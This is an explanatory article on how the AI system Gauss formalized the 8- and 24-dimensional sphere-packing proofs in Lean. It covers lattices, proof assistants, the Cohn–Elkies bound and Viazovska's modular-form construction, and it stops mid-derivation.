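# How the AI system Gauss formalized the sphere-packing proofs in 8 and 24 dimensions

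## What is the sphere packing problem, and what does it mean to formalize a proof?

Gauss is an AI system, built by the company Math, Inc., that writes mathematical proofs in a form a computer can check. In early 2026 it completed such proofs of two theorems about packing equal balls as densely as possible. In 8-dimensional space the densest packing comes from a grid of points called the E8 lattice, and in 24-dimensional space it comes from another called the Leech lattice. Maryna Viazovska proved the 8-dimensional theorem in March 2016 and, a week later, proved the 24-dimensional one with Henry Cohn, Abhinav Kumar, Stephen Miller and Danylo Radchenko. She won a Fields Medal in 2022. In early 2024 Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, began translating the 8-dimensional proof into computer-checkable form. A small team joined them, and Gauss built on the team's work. According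 to the maintainers of the Sphere Packing Project, the head of Math, Inc. told Hariharan on 30 January 2026 that Gauss had finished dimension 8. The team and the company announced the result jointly on 23 February, and the company announced dimension 24 in early March.

### Packings and their density

A sphere packing is an arrangement of equal-sized balls in n-dimensional space. The balls may touch but not overlap. Its density is the fraction of space that the balls fill.

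In two dimensions the balls are discs, like coins on a table. Murtagh, in *OpenAI cracks the hidden math*, compares two ways of arranging them. Coins in straight rows and columns cover π/4 of the table, or about 78.5 percent. If every second row shifts sideways by half a coin, the rows fit closer together, each coin touches six others, and the coverage rises to about 90.7 percent.

Because space is infinite, the fraction of it that a packing fills needs a definition. Mathematicians measure the share of a ball of radius R around the origin that the packing fills, then let R grow without limit. For a regular packing, the share approaches a single number. For an irregular one, it may keep fluctuating, so they define the density as the limit superior, which is roughly the highest value the share keeps returning to. The sphere packing problem in dimension n is to find the supremum of the densities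 of all packings, which is the smallest number that no packing's density exceeds. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) call this number the sphere packing constant in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*.

The definition applies even to spaces we cannot picture. A point in 8-dimensional space is a list of eight numbers, and Pythagoras's theorem gives the distance between two points. High-dimensional spaces are also used in engineering. A transmitter can encode a message as a long list of numbers, which noise shifts slightly. The receiver can recover the original if the possible messages are the centres of balls that do not overlap. A denser packing allows more messages for the same power.

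Cohn (2025), in *Sphere packing and the magic dimensions 8 and 24*, gives the exact answer in five dimensions:

| Dimension | Densest packing | Density | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Segments laid end to end | 1 | Trivial |
| 2 | Hexagonal lattice | π/√12 ≈ 0.9069 | Axel Thue, 1892 |
| 3 | The grocer's stack of oranges | π/√18 ≈ 0.7405 | Thomas Hales, 1998 |
| 8 | E8 lattice | π⁴/384 ≈ 0.2537 | Viazovska, 2016 |
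| 24 | Leech lattice | π¹²/12! ≈ 0.00193 | Cohn, Kumar, Miller, Radchenko and Viazovska, 2016 |

de Laat and Vallentin (2016), in *A Breakthrough in Sphere Packing*, credit László Fejes Tóth with the first rigorous proof in dimension 2, in 1940. The Kepler conjecture, which is the 3-dimensional case, dates from 1611, and Hales later led a project that checked his own proof of it by computer.

The jump from 3 dimensions to 8 looks odd, and Cohn himself wonders how anyone can understand 8 dimensions without understanding 4 through 7. Part of the explanation is that each dimension has its own peculiarities. Stacking layers of the best packing from one dimension down works for oranges, but it fails as a general method by dimension 10. In dimension 36, at the time of Cohn's lecture, the densest known packing and the lowest proven upper limit on density differed by a factor of 52. In August 2026,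 OpenAI announced that its model Astra had made an advance on the general high-dimensional problem, which Murtagh describes as breaking a 48-year-old barrier.

Dimension 4 may soon be added to the table. The natural candidate for the densest packing is the D4 lattice, the set of points whose coordinates are integers that add up to an even number, with density π²/16 ≈ 0.617. In September, Bhattacharjee, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) presented a proof that no packing is denser, in *The Sphere Packing Problem in Dimension 4 and the Twenty-Four-Cell Conjecture*. A computer has checked only parts of the proof, so for now verifying it requires experts to read some 140 pages.

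### The E8 lattice

A lattice is a regular grid of points, closed under addition and subtraction. The E8 lattice consists of all points (x₁, …, x₈) whose coordinates have an even sum and are either all integers or all halves of odd integers. For example, (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½) belong to it, but (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) does not, because its coordinates add up to 1.

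We turn the lattice into a packing by putting a ball at every point and making the balls as large as possible without overlapping. The density is the volume of one ball times the number of centres per unit of volume.

The radius of the balls is half the shortest distance between two lattice points. The difference of two lattice points is also a lattice point, so this distance is the length of the shortest nonzero lattice point. If the coordinates are integers with an even sum, their squares also have an even sum, because an integer and its square are both even or both odd. The squared length is then a positive even number, so it is at least 2. If the coordinates are halves of odd integers, each of the eight squares is at least ¼, so the squared length is also at least 2. Both example points above have squared length exactly 2, so the shortest distance is √2 and the balls have radius √2/2.

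The same reasoning shows that each ball touches 240 others. Of the points at distance √2 from the origin, 112 have integer coordinates (two are ±1 and the rest are 0), and 128 have every coordinate equal to ±½, with an even number of minus signs. In 1979 Andrew Odlyzko and Neil Sloane, and independently Vladimir Levenshtein, proved that a ball in 8 dimensions can touch at most 240 non-overlapping balls of its own size.

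The E8 packing has one centre per unit of volume. Points with integer coordinates occur once per unit of volume, and the half with an even coordinate sum form a lattice called D8, which has one point for every two units of volume. The other points of E8 are D8 shifted by (½, …, ½), which adds one more point for every two units.

An 8-dimensional ball of radius r has volume π⁴r⁸/24. When r = √2/2, r⁸ is 1/16, so the volume is π⁴/384, or about 0.2537. There is one ball per unit of volume, so this is also the density of the packing.

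Balls in high dimensions leave a lot of room between them, so E8 fills only a quarter of space, compared with 91 percent for the coins. But E8 is still sixteen times as dense as the packing with a ball at every integer point of 8-dimensional space, which fills about 1.6 percent.

Cohn's lecture explains why this works in dimension 8 in particular. In every dimension n, the integer points with even coordinate sum form a lattice called Dₙ, whose nearest points are √2 apart. The point (½, …, ½) is in a hole of this lattice, at distance √n/2 from the nearest lattice points. Below dimension 8, that distance is less than √2, so another ball of the same size will not fit. At n = 8 it equals √2 exactly, so a second copy of D₈ fits in the holes and doubles the density.

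### The Leech lattice

John Leech found his lattice in 1965, building it from the Golay code, an error-correcting code of 1949. The construction resembles E8's but is more complicated. Like E8, the lattice has one point per unit of volume. Its 196,560 shortest nonzero vectors have length 2, so each ball has radius 1 and touches 196,560 others. The density is therefore the volume of a 24-dimensional ball of radius 1, which is π¹²/12!, or just under 0.2%.

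Both lattices are "even" and "unimodular". In an even lattice, the squared distance between any two points is an even integer. A unimodular lattice equals its dual, the set of all points whose inner product with every lattice point is an integer. Lattices with both properties exist only in dimensions divisible by 8. De Laat and Vallentin report that there is one in dimension 8, two in dimension 16, 24 in dimension 24, and more than a billion in dimension 32. The one in dimension 8 is E8. John Conway showed in 1969 that the Leech lattice is the only one of the 24 in dimension 24 with no vectors of length √2.

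Mathematicians had good reason to think these packings were the densest possible long before 2016. Hans Blichfeldt proved in 1935 that no lattice in dimension 8 is denser than E8, and Cohn and Kumar proved the same for the Leech lattice in dimension 24 in 2004. But not every packing is a lattice, and the densest known packing in dimension 10 is one that isn't. The 2016 theorems show that no packing of any kind, however irregular, is denser than E8 in dimension 8 or the Leech lattice in dimension 24. *The sphere packing problem in dimension 24* (Cohn, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) also proves that no other periodic packing, meaning one that repeats along some lattice, is as dense as the Leech lattice.

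### How a proof assistant works

Proofs in mathematics journals skip steps that a trained reader can fill in. Formalizing a proof means writing its definitions, statements and reasoning in a language that lets a computer check every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formalized proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in principle do this by hand, but there are far too many steps, so mathematicians use software called a proof assistant.

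The first of these, Automath, dates from 1967. Gauss formalized the sphere-packing proofs in Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while working at Microsoft. Hales calls Lean the most popular of them among mathematicians. It is both a programming language and a proof checker.

The E8 lattice supplies a small example. Adding two of its points must give another of its points, and to verify this one needs, among other things, the fact that two even numbers have an even sum. In Lean:

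```lean
theorem sum_of_two_evens (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨r + s, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement. It introduces two integers, `a` and `b`, and two hypotheses, `ha` and `hb`, which say that `a` and `b` are even. The conclusion is that `a + b` is even. Everything after `:= by` is the proof. In Lean's library, an even number is one that equals r + r for some r, so the first two lines of the proof unpack the hypotheses into a = r + r and b = s + s. The last line gives r + s as the number whose double is a + b, and `omega` proves the remaining routine arithmetic. `omega` is a tactic, a small program that searches for proofs of a particular kind, in this case about sums and inequalities of whole numbers.

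Nobody has to trust `omega`, because Lean checks the proof it produces. Lean turns the whole script into a single object, called a proof term, in which every inference is explicit, and passes it to the kernel, a small core program that only checks such terms. In Lean's logic, each statement is a type, as "integer" is a type in an ordinary programming language, and a proof is an object of that type. The kernel checks that the proof term has the type of the statement being proved, and rejects the term if any inference is wrong. Hariharan (2026), in *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, traces the idea back to Automath.

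The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote it. An AI system that makes many mistakes can therefore still be useful here, because the kernel rejects its incorrect proofs and the system can try again.

Lean also lets you leave out a proof. If you replace the three lines above with the word `sorry`, Lean issues a warning but carries on, and later proofs can cite the theorem as if it were finished. People plan a large formalization by stating the lemmas first, with a `sorry` under each, and then replacing the sorries one by one. A development with none left is called "sorry-free" and has no gaps.

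Hardly anyone would write those three lines, because Mathlib, Lean's main shared library, already contains the fact, and `ha.add hb` is a complete proof that cites it. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started Mathlib in 2017. According to Hales, it now has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors. How hard a formalization is depends a good deal on what the library already covers. If a definition is missing, someone has to write it and prove the basic facts that make it usable.

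Hariharan and colleagues state the 8-dimensional theorem as `SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density`, which is no longer than the example. Its meaning depends entirely on the definitions behind those names. A packing, for instance, is defined as a set of centres together with a positive number, the separation, such that any two distinct centres are at least that far apart. The balls are then defined around the centres, with half the separation as their radius. The kernel guarantees that the proof establishes this formal equation, but it cannot check whether the definitions match what geometers mean by a packing or a density. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, includes that comparison among the things someone must check before accepting a Lean proof of a claimed result.

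### From a paper to a Lean project

A published proof is usually too compressed to type straight into Lean, so teams begin with a blueprint. This is a much more detailed version of the argument in ordinary mathematical language, split into small statements, each linked to the ones it depends on. Viazovska wrote the first version of the blueprint for dimension 8. The project's home page, Formalising Sphere Packing in Lean, has a graph of these dependencies, so a volunteer can pick one lemma and work on it without mastering the whole proof.

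The volunteer then submits the code as a pull request, a proposed change to the project's shared repository. Sphere Packing in Lean requires the change to pass automatic checks and get a reviewer's approval before it is merged. The kernel has already largely checked correctness, so the reviewer considers whether the lemma is general enough to reuse, whether it duplicates something in Mathlib, and whether other people will be able to read it.

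In autoformalization, an AI system does the translation. Hales describes the full version, in which the AI reads a paper and outputs the formal proof. In dimension 8, Gauss started from the team's blueprint and Lean code, not just a paper. For dimension 24, Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* gives the original paper as the only input, though Gauss also searched the literature when it needed to.

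### Why formalize a proof that experts already accept?

The obvious reason to formalize a proof is to find mistakes. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, one of the best-known advocates of Lean, told Live Science that he took up formalization because he was worried that human proofs were incomplete and incorrect. That worry had some basis in dimension 3, where Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture ran to more than 300 pages and relied heavily on computer calculations.

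It has much less force in dimension 8. Mathematicians accepted Viazovska's proof quickly, and within months de Laat and Vallentin wrote that it was relatively easy to understand and could be checked with essentially no help from a computer. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026), who supervises Hariharan's doctorate and directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics, writes that the formalization "on its own, is close to worthless", since nobody doubted the theorem.

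The people on the project had other goals too. Hariharan wanted to learn the mathematics from the person who had invented it, and spelling out every step for a computer is a demanding way to learn. The team also wanted to write code that others could build on. Viazovska's proof uses modular forms, highly symmetric functions that appear throughout number theory, and once their theory is in a shared library, anyone can cite it in proofs unrelated to spheres. Hariharan and colleagues describe the goal as a proof that is readable, maintainable and reusable. The kernel checks for none of these qualities, so the team still had much of what it had set out to do left when Gauss's proof passed.

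## How can a single function prove that a packing is the densest possible?

In *New upper bounds on sphere packings I* (2003), Cohn and Noam Elkies proved that any function with certain sign properties gives an upper limit on the density of every packing. If some function gives a limit equal to E8's density, then no packing can be denser than E8. This avoids comparing E8 with other packings one at a time, which could never prove that it is the densest because there are infinitely many packings and most of them have no pattern. Gorbachev found essentially the same theorem independently, and both versions build on limits that Philippe Delsarte worked out for error-correcting codes in 1972.

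### Waves and lattices

The theorem relies on the Fourier transform, which breaks a function into waves. Each point y of n-dimensional space corresponds to a wave with flat, parallel crests, perpendicular to the direction of y and 1/|y| apart. The Fourier transform of a function f is another function, f̂, whose value at y is the amount of that wave in f:

f̂(y) = ∫ f(x) e^(−2πi⟨x,y⟩) dx

Here ⟨x,y⟩ is the inner product of x and y, and the exponential combines a cosine and a sine. At y = 0 the wave is constant, so f̂(0) is the integral of f over all of space. Conversely, adding up the waves at the origin recovers f(0), which is therefore the integral of f̂.

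Poisson summation connects the two functions through a lattice. Let Λ be a lattice with one point for every V units of volume, and let Λ* be its dual lattice. If f is smooth and dies away fast enough, then

Σ f(x) over all x in Λ = (1/V) × Σ f̂(y) over all y in Λ*

Cohn (2016) explains why in *A conceptual breakthrough in sphere packing*. If we put a copy of f at every lattice point and add the copies, the total repeats along the lattice, so it contains only waves that do too. Those are the waves with y in Λ*, because a wave returns to its starting value after a step x exactly when ⟨x,y⟩ is a whole number. Each of these waves appears in the total with coefficient f̂(y)/V. Both sides equal the total's value at the origin, since the left side adds up the copies there and the right side adds up the waves.

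A simple example shows that the two sides agree. The bell curve e^(−πx²) is its own Fourier transform. If Λ is the set of even integers, then V = 2 and Λ* consists of all multiples of ½. The left side is 1 + 2e^(−4π) + …, or about 1.000007, nearly all of which comes from the origin. The right side is ½ × (1 + 0.912 + 0.086 + 0.002 + …), which is also about 1.000007.

### The Cohn–Elkies theorem

Scale every packing so that its balls have radius ½, which puts the centres at least 1 apart. Let f be a real-valued function that decays fast enough for Poisson summation, and suppose that

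- f is not identically zero,
- f(x) ≤ 0 whenever |x| ≥ 1, and
- f̂(y) ≥ 0 for every y.

Then no packing has more than f(0)/f̂(0) centres per unit of volume. Multiplying by the volume of a ball of radius ½ turns this into a limit on the density, the Cohn–Elkies bound. (If f̂(0) is zero, the limit is infinite and the theorem is true but useless.)

For a lattice packing, the proof evaluates the Poisson sum in two ways:

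1. f(0) ≥ Σ f(x) over Λ. Every nonzero lattice point is at least 1 from the origin, so its term is zero or negative, and dropping it can only raise the sum.
2. Σ f(x) over Λ = (1/V) × Σ f̂(y) over Λ*. This is Poisson summation.
3. (1/V) × Σ f̂(y) over Λ* ≥ f̂(0)/V. No term is negative, so dropping all but the one at y = 0 can only lower the sum.

Together these give f(0) ≥ f̂(0)/V, or 1/V ≤ f(0)/f̂(0). Since 1/V is the number of centres per unit of volume, this inequality is the theorem's upper bound on density.

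In one dimension, a triangular function is enough. Let f(x) = 1 − |x| between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere. Its Fourier transform is (sin πy / πy)², which is never negative, and both f(0) and f̂(0) equal 1. So a line has room for at most one segment of length 1 per unit of length, an obvious bound that is also exact. In higher dimensions, the same construction shows only that the density is at most 1.

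### From lattices to every packing

A periodic packing may have several balls in each repeating cell of its lattice Λ. If there are N balls per cell, with centres v₁, …, v_N, the packing has N/V centres per unit volume, and the differences between centres are the vectors x + vⱼ − vₖ, with x in Λ.

Shifting a function by v multiplies the amount of wave y in it by e^(2πi⟨y,v⟩). Poisson summation for one pair of balls therefore has a factor e^(2πi⟨y,vⱼ−vₖ⟩) in each term on the right. Such a factor can be negative or complex, which would spoil step 3. But if we add up the equations for all pairs j and k, the factors combine:

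Σ e^(2πi⟨y,vⱼ−vₖ⟩) over all j and k = |Σ e^(2πi⟨y,vⱼ⟩) over all j|²

This holds because the part that depends on k is the complex conjugate of the part that depends on j, and a number times its conjugate is its squared absolute value. The full equation is

Σ f(x + vⱼ − vₖ) over all j, k and x = (1/V) × Σ f̂(y) |Σ e^(2πi⟨y,vⱼ⟩) over all j|² over all y in Λ*

and no term on the right is negative.

On the left, the difference between two centres is zero only when j = k and x = 0, which happens N times. All other differences have length at least 1, so the left side is at most N f(0). On the right, the N exponentials in the y = 0 term all equal 1, so that term is N² f̂(0)/V. So N f(0) ≥ N² f̂(0)/V, and N/V is at most f(0)/f̂(0), just as for a lattice.

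That leaves packings that never repeat. Okounkov (2022), in *The magic of 8 and 24*, gives the usual argument. If you take a cube of side L from the packing, remove the balls that cross its boundary, and fill space with copies of the cube, you get a periodic packing. The number of balls removed grows at most like Lⁿ⁻¹, while the cube's volume grows like Lⁿ, so the loss of density is negligible for a large cube. Periodic packings therefore come as close as you like to the best possible density, and any upper bound on their density holds for every packing. In most dimensions, it is unknown whether a periodic packing reaches the best density, but the proof does not require this. The blueprint for Sphere Packing in Lean makes this reduction a separate theorem, which equates the sphere packing constant with its counterpart for periodic packings.

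### When the bound is exact

E8 is easier to work with at its natural size, where the shortest distance between points is √2 and V = 1. The second condition then becomes f(x) ≤ 0 whenever |x| ≥ √2. The limit f(0)/f̂(0) matches E8 exactly when it equals 1. A function that achieves this is called a magic function for E8.

If the two ends of the three-step argument above are equal, every term we dropped must be zero. So f must vanish at every nonzero point of E8, and f̂ must vanish at every nonzero point of the dual lattice, which is also E8.

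We can also assume that f depends only on the distance from the origin, because averaging f over all rotations preserves every condition. Then f̂ depends only on distance too. The nonzero distances in E8 are √(2n) for n = 1, 2, 3, …, and both functions must be zero at all of them.

The sign conditions determine how f and f̂ reach zero. Since f̂ is never negative, it can touch zero but not cross it, so its zero at each √(2n) has even order, which in the simplest case is two. Beyond √2, f is never positive, so the same is true of its zeros at √4, √6 and so on. At √2, f has to change sign. If it were already zero or negative slightly closer in, the theorem would apply with a shorter minimum distance and give a limit below the density of E8, which is impossible because E8 is an actual packing.

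Conversely, Cohn notes that a smooth, rapidly decaying function f would settle the problem if both f and f̂ had these zeros and no others. Poisson summation over E8 would give f(0) = f̂(0), and the inequalities would follow, after changing the sign of f if necessary. For the Leech lattice, the function needs the same zeros except √2, because the shortest distance between lattice points is 2.

Such a function would also show that no other periodic packing is as dense as E8. In a packing of equal density, every distance between centres would have to be a zero of f, and therefore the square root of an even integer. Cohn and Elkies proved that the centres must then form an even unimodular lattice, and E8 is the only such lattice in dimension 8.

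### Why the function was hard to find

It is easy to choose the zeros of a function f or the zeros of its transform f̂, but hard to choose both at once. Each value of f̂ depends on the values of f everywhere, so any change that gives f a new zero alters the whole of f̂. Cohn compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which has the same mathematical source.

In one dimension, you can build the function by multiplying together one factor for each zero. Cohn and Elkies did this and obtained (sin πx / πx)² / (1 − x²), whose transform is nonnegative and vanishes outside the interval from −1 to 1. They also showed that no function whose transform vanishes outside a bounded region can work for E8, because the zeros of such a function cannot crowd together indefinitely, as the zeros for E8 do. The gap between the E8 zeros at √2 and √4 is about 0.59, but near distance 10 the gaps are about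 0.1.

So they looked for approximations by computer, using polynomials in |x|² multiplied by e^(−π|x|²), a family that the Fourier transform maps to itself. They forced a few double zeros, then moved them to bring the last sign change of f as close to the origin as possible, since a smaller distance gives a tighter upper bound on density.

With 11 forced zeros, the square of that distance came to 2.0000005 in dimension 8, where a magic function would give exactly 2. The resulting bound was too high by a factor of 1.000001 in dimension 8, and the factor in dimension 24 was 1.0007071. The best earlier bounds were too high by about 1.2 percent in dimension 8 and 27 percent in dimension 24. The search also moved the zeros towards the distances in the two lattices. In dimension 24, the squares of the first four forced zeros were 6.001, 8.003, 10.010 and 12.029, close to the 6, 8, 10 and 12 of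 the Leech lattice.

These bounds were rigorous because Cohn and Elkies checked the signs in exact arithmetic. But a magic function needs infinitely many zeros and a polynomial has only finitely many, so no function in this family could bring the bound down to the density of the best known packing. Cohn and Elkies conjectured that magic functions exist in dimensions 2, 8 and 24, but could not find one for any of them.

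### Why it fails in most dimensions

The theorem holds in every dimension, but the best limit it gives is usually too high. Cohn's 2016 article lists the densest known packings beside numerical values of the bound, including these:

| Dimension | Densest known packing | Cohn–Elkies bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7405 | 0.7797 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.6169 | 0.6477 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 0.3729 | 0.4177 | 1.12 |
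| 8 | 0.2537 | 0.2537 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.0495 | 0.0838 | 1.69 |
| 16 | 0.0147 | 0.0252 | 1.71 |
| 24 | 0.00193 | 0.00193 | 1 |

The squared distance at which f changes sign is 2 in dimension 8 and 4 in dimension 24. In dimension 16, the computations converge to 3.02526, a number that nobody had identified when Cohn wrote. It is close to 3, the midpoint of the other two values, but not equal to it.

A numerical search can miss a better function, so it cannot rule one out. The proof of the Cohn–Elkies bound requires only a collection of distances, none too short, with nonnegative weights and a nonnegative Fourier transform. In *Dual linear programming bounds for sphere packing via modular forms* (2019), Cohn and Triantafillou constructed such collections that need not come from any packing. The proof applies to these too, so no function can bring the Cohn–Elkies bound below the density that a packing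 with those distances and weights would have.

According to *A dual linear programming bound for sphere packing in dimension 36* (Jumagulov, 2026), arguments of this kind had shown by July 2026 that the bound exceeds the true maximum in dimensions 3, 4, 5, 6, 12 and 16. Viazovska, de Courcy-Ireland and Dostert proved the case of dimension 6 in *Six-dimensional sphere packing and linear programming* (2022). The known result is weaker in dimensions 20, 28, 32 and 36, where no function can prove the best known packing optimal, but a denser packing that matches the bound might still exist. In dimension 36, Jumagulov showed that the bound is at least 32.9 times the best known density.

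Other dimensions need other methods. In their proof for dimension 4, Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that for balls of radius 1, the region of space closer to one centre than to any other always has a volume of at least 8. Thue's theorem settled the packing problem in dimension 2 long ago, but the conjectured magic function was still missing in July 2026, as *Linear Programming Bounds for Fibered Sphere Packings* (2026) notes. OpenAI has since found magic functions in the plane for a related bound, on the energy of points that repel one another. Faulhuber and Petersen (2026) built on that result in *Uniqueness of the hexagonal lattice's universal optimality* to show that the hexagonal lattice is the only periodic arrangement with the least energy.

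### Thirteen years of better approximations

The numerical evidence in dimensions 8 and 24 became very strong. According to de Laat and Vallentin, Cohn and Kumar used a polynomial of degree 803, with 3,000-digit coefficients, to show that no packing in dimension 24 is denser than the Leech lattice by more than a factor of 1 + 1.65 × 10⁻³⁰. Cohn and Miller later reduced the excess to about 10⁻⁵¹. They also noticed that the magic function for E8, scaled so that f(0) = 1, seemed to begin 1 − (27/10)|x|², and its Fourier transform 1 − (3/2)|x|². These simple fractions suggested that there might be an exact formula, but the later coefficients did not appear to be rational.

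Cohn at first worried that someone else would find an easy solution and leave him feeling foolish. But as the years passed, he "began to fear that nobody would solve it", as he recalled in a speech that Okounkov quotes.

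## How did Viazovska build that function from modular forms?

Cohn recalls that number theorists had hoped since 2003 to build the magic functions from modular forms. These were a natural guess because they are highly symmetric functions with close ties to lattices. But a modular form takes a complex number as its input and a magic function takes a distance, and nobody knew how to turn the first into the second. Viazovska (2016), in *The sphere packing problem in dimension 8*, found an integral that does this, which gave an exact formula for the magic function of E8.

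### Two symmetries

Modular forms are functions on the upper half-plane, which consists of the complex numbers z = x + iy with y > 0. Two moves matter there. The move z → z + 1 shifts everything one step to the right. The move z → −1/z exchanges the region near 0 with the region far up the plane, and leaves the point i where it is. A modular form of weight k is a function f, differentiable in the complex sense, that changes in a simple way under both moves,

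f(z + 1) = f(z) and f(−1/z) = zᵏ f(z),

and stays bounded as z goes up towards i∞.

Because f repeats with period 1, we can write it as a series in powers of q = e^(2πiz). High in the half-plane q is tiny, so the first term or two give almost the whole value. Two basic examples, of weights 4 and 6, are

E₄ = 1 + 240q + 2160q² + 6720q³ + …

E₆ = 1 − 504q − 16632q² − 122976q³ − …

The coefficient of qⁿ in E₄ is 240 times the sum of the cubes of the divisors of n, and in E₆ it is −504 times the sum of the divisors' fifth powers.

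The name E₄ has nothing to do with the name of the E8 lattice, but the function does have something to do with the lattice. E8 has 240 points at distance √2 from the origin and 2,160 at distance 2, and the later coefficients of E₄ count its points at the later distances. To see why, take the function e^(πi|x|²z) on 8-dimensional space. When z = it, this is the bell curve e^(−πt|x|²). For any z in the upper half-plane, its Fourier transform is

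z⁻⁴ e^(πi|y|²(−1/z)),

which is a function of the same kind with −1/z in place of z. Now add up e^(πi|x|²z) over all the points of E8 and call the total Θ(z). Poisson summation gives Θ(z) = z⁻⁴ Θ(−1/z), which is the second symmetry with k = 4. The first symmetry holds because every squared length in E8 is even. So Θ is a modular form of weight 4. Modular forms are scarce, and only one of weight 4 has constant term 1, so Θ must be E₄.

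All modular forms with these two symmetries are polynomials in E₄ and E₆. The one Viazovska needed besides these two is the discriminant, of weight 12:

Δ = (E₄³ − E₆²)/1728 = q − 24q² + 252q³ − …

Δ also equals the infinite product q(1 − q)²⁴(1 − q²)²⁴(1 − q³)²⁴…, and none of its factors is zero in the upper half-plane. So Δ has no zeros there, and we can divide by it.

### E₂ and the theta functions

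There is no modular form of weight 2. The series that ought to be one, with plain sums of divisors as coefficients, is

E₂ = 1 − 24q − 72q² − 96q³ − …

It repeats with period 1, but the other symmetry comes with a correction:

E₂(−1/z) = z² E₂(z) − 6iz/π.

A function like this, which obeys the symmetries up to a controlled correction, is called quasimodular. Viazovska's construction depends on that correction.

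These rules can give exact values. The move z → −1/z fixes the point i, so E₆(i) = i⁶ E₆(i) = −E₆(i), which means E₆(i) = 0. For E₂, the same step gives E₂(i) = −E₂(i) + 6/π, so E₂(i) = 3/π.

The other half of the construction uses theta functions, which are sums of terms like e^(πin²z) over all integers n. Only their fourth powers matter here. In the notation of Lee (2024), in *Algebraic proof of modular form inequalities for optimal sphere packings*, these are

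H₂ = (Σ e^(πi(n+½)²z))⁴ = 16q^(1/2) + 64q^(3/2) + …

H₃ = (Σ e^(πin²z))⁴ = 1 + 8q^(1/2) + 24q + …

H₄ = (Σ (−1)ⁿ e^(πin²z))⁴ = 1 − 8q^(1/2) + 24q − …

They satisfy H₃ = H₂ + H₄, an identity of Jacobi's. None of them is a modular form in the sense above, but the two moves only shuffle them among themselves:

| Function | Value at z + 1 | Value at −1/z |
|---|---|---|
| H₂ | −H₂ | −z² H₄ |
| H₃ | H₄ | −z² H₃ |
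| H₄ | H₃ | −z² H₂ |

### Splitting the problem in two

Because the magic function f depends only on the distance r from the origin, applying the Fourier transform to it twice gives back f. So the transform multiplies the half-sum (f + f̂)/2 by +1 and the half-difference (f − f̂)/2 by −1. Functions that the transform only multiplies by a constant are called its eigenfunctions. Both f and f̂ have double zeros at √4, √6, √8 and so on, and the two halves therefore have them too. This lets us look for each half separately, without having to control a function and its transform at the same time.

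Bell curves offer an easy way to make eigenfunctions. Mix them together, giving the curve e^(−πr²t) the weight w(t):

∫ w(t) e^(−πr²t) dt, for t from 0 to ∞.

In 8 dimensions the transform of e^(−πr²t) is t⁻⁴ e^(−πr²/t), so transforming the mixture changes its weight from w(t) to t² w(1/t). The mixture is an eigenfunction if t² w(1/t) = ±w(t). This condition closely resembles the second symmetry of a modular form, since −1/z is i/t when z = it.

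But this recipe doesn't control where the zeros fall. Cohn notes that it also uses only half of what a modular form offers, since it leaves out the symmetry z → z + 1.

Viazovska forced the zeros by multiplying the mixture by sin²(πr²/2), which has a double zero at every distance √(2n). With this factor, the simple calculation of the Fourier transform stops working, and it is no longer obvious which weights give eigenfunctions. Her answer, which Cohn calls the heart of the paper, uses the symmetry z → z + 1.

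### The part that the transform leaves alone

For the +1 half, Viazovska used

φ₀ = (E₂E₄ − E₆)²/Δ = 518400q + 31104000q² + …

This function repeats with period 1. Under z → −1/z, the correction to E₂ turns E₂E₄ − E₆ into z⁶(E₂E₄ − E₆ − (6i/πz)E₄), while Δ becomes z¹²Δ. Squaring, dividing and multiplying by z² gives

z² φ₀(−1/z) = z² φ₀(z) − (12i/π) z φ₋₂(z) − (36/π²) φ₋₄(z),

where φ₋₂ = E₄(E₂E₄ − E₆)/Δ and φ₋₄ = E₄²/Δ. Call this function P(z). It is a quadratic polynomial in z, except that its coefficients are functions of period 1 instead of constants.

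For r > √2, let

a(r) = −4 sin²(πr²/2) ∫ P(z) e^(πir²z) dz,

where z runs from 0 straight up the imaginary axis to i∞. The restriction on r is there because φ₋₄ begins with 1/q, so P grows like e^(2πt) at the point it. The factor e^(πir²z) shrinks like e^(−πr²t), which wins only if r² > 2.

Three steps turn this into a formula that works at every distance.

1. Expand the sine. Since −4 sin²(πr²/2) = e^(πir²) − 2 + e^(−πir²), and multiplying e^(πir²z) by e^(±πir²) replaces z with z ± 1, a(r) is a sum of three integrals. They run up the vertical lines that start at −1, 0 and 1, and in them P(z + 1), −2P(z) and P(z − 1) multiply e^(πir²z).
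2. Move the paths. By Cauchy's theorem, the integral of a complex-differentiable function depends only on where the path starts and ends. The integrand dies away at the top, so the path from −1 can go to the point i first and then straight up, and so can the path from 1.
3. Combine the three integrals above i. They now share a path, and their sum contains P(z + 1) − 2P(z) + P(z − 1). For any quadratic polynomial, this second difference is twice the leading coefficient. The coefficients of P have period 1, so they behave like constants here, and the result is 2φ₀(z).

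The third step is where E₂ earns its place. Its correction adds just the lower-order terms that a second difference removes. What remains is a sum of four integrals:

| Path of z | Function multiplying e^(πir²z) |
|---|---|
| −1 to i | P(z + 1) |
| 1 to i | P(z − 1) |
| 0 to i | −2P(z) |
| i to i∞ | 2φ₀(z) |

The growing terms are gone, and all four integrals converge for every r. Viazovska defines a to be this sum. She shows that a is smooth and decays faster than any inverse power of r, which is more than Poisson summation requires.

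The distance r now appears only in e^(πir²z), so we can find the Fourier transform by transforming that factor. It becomes z⁻⁴ e^(πir²(−1/z)). Substitute w = −1/z, so that z⁻⁴ dz = w² dw. The path from −1 to i becomes the path from 1 to i. On it,

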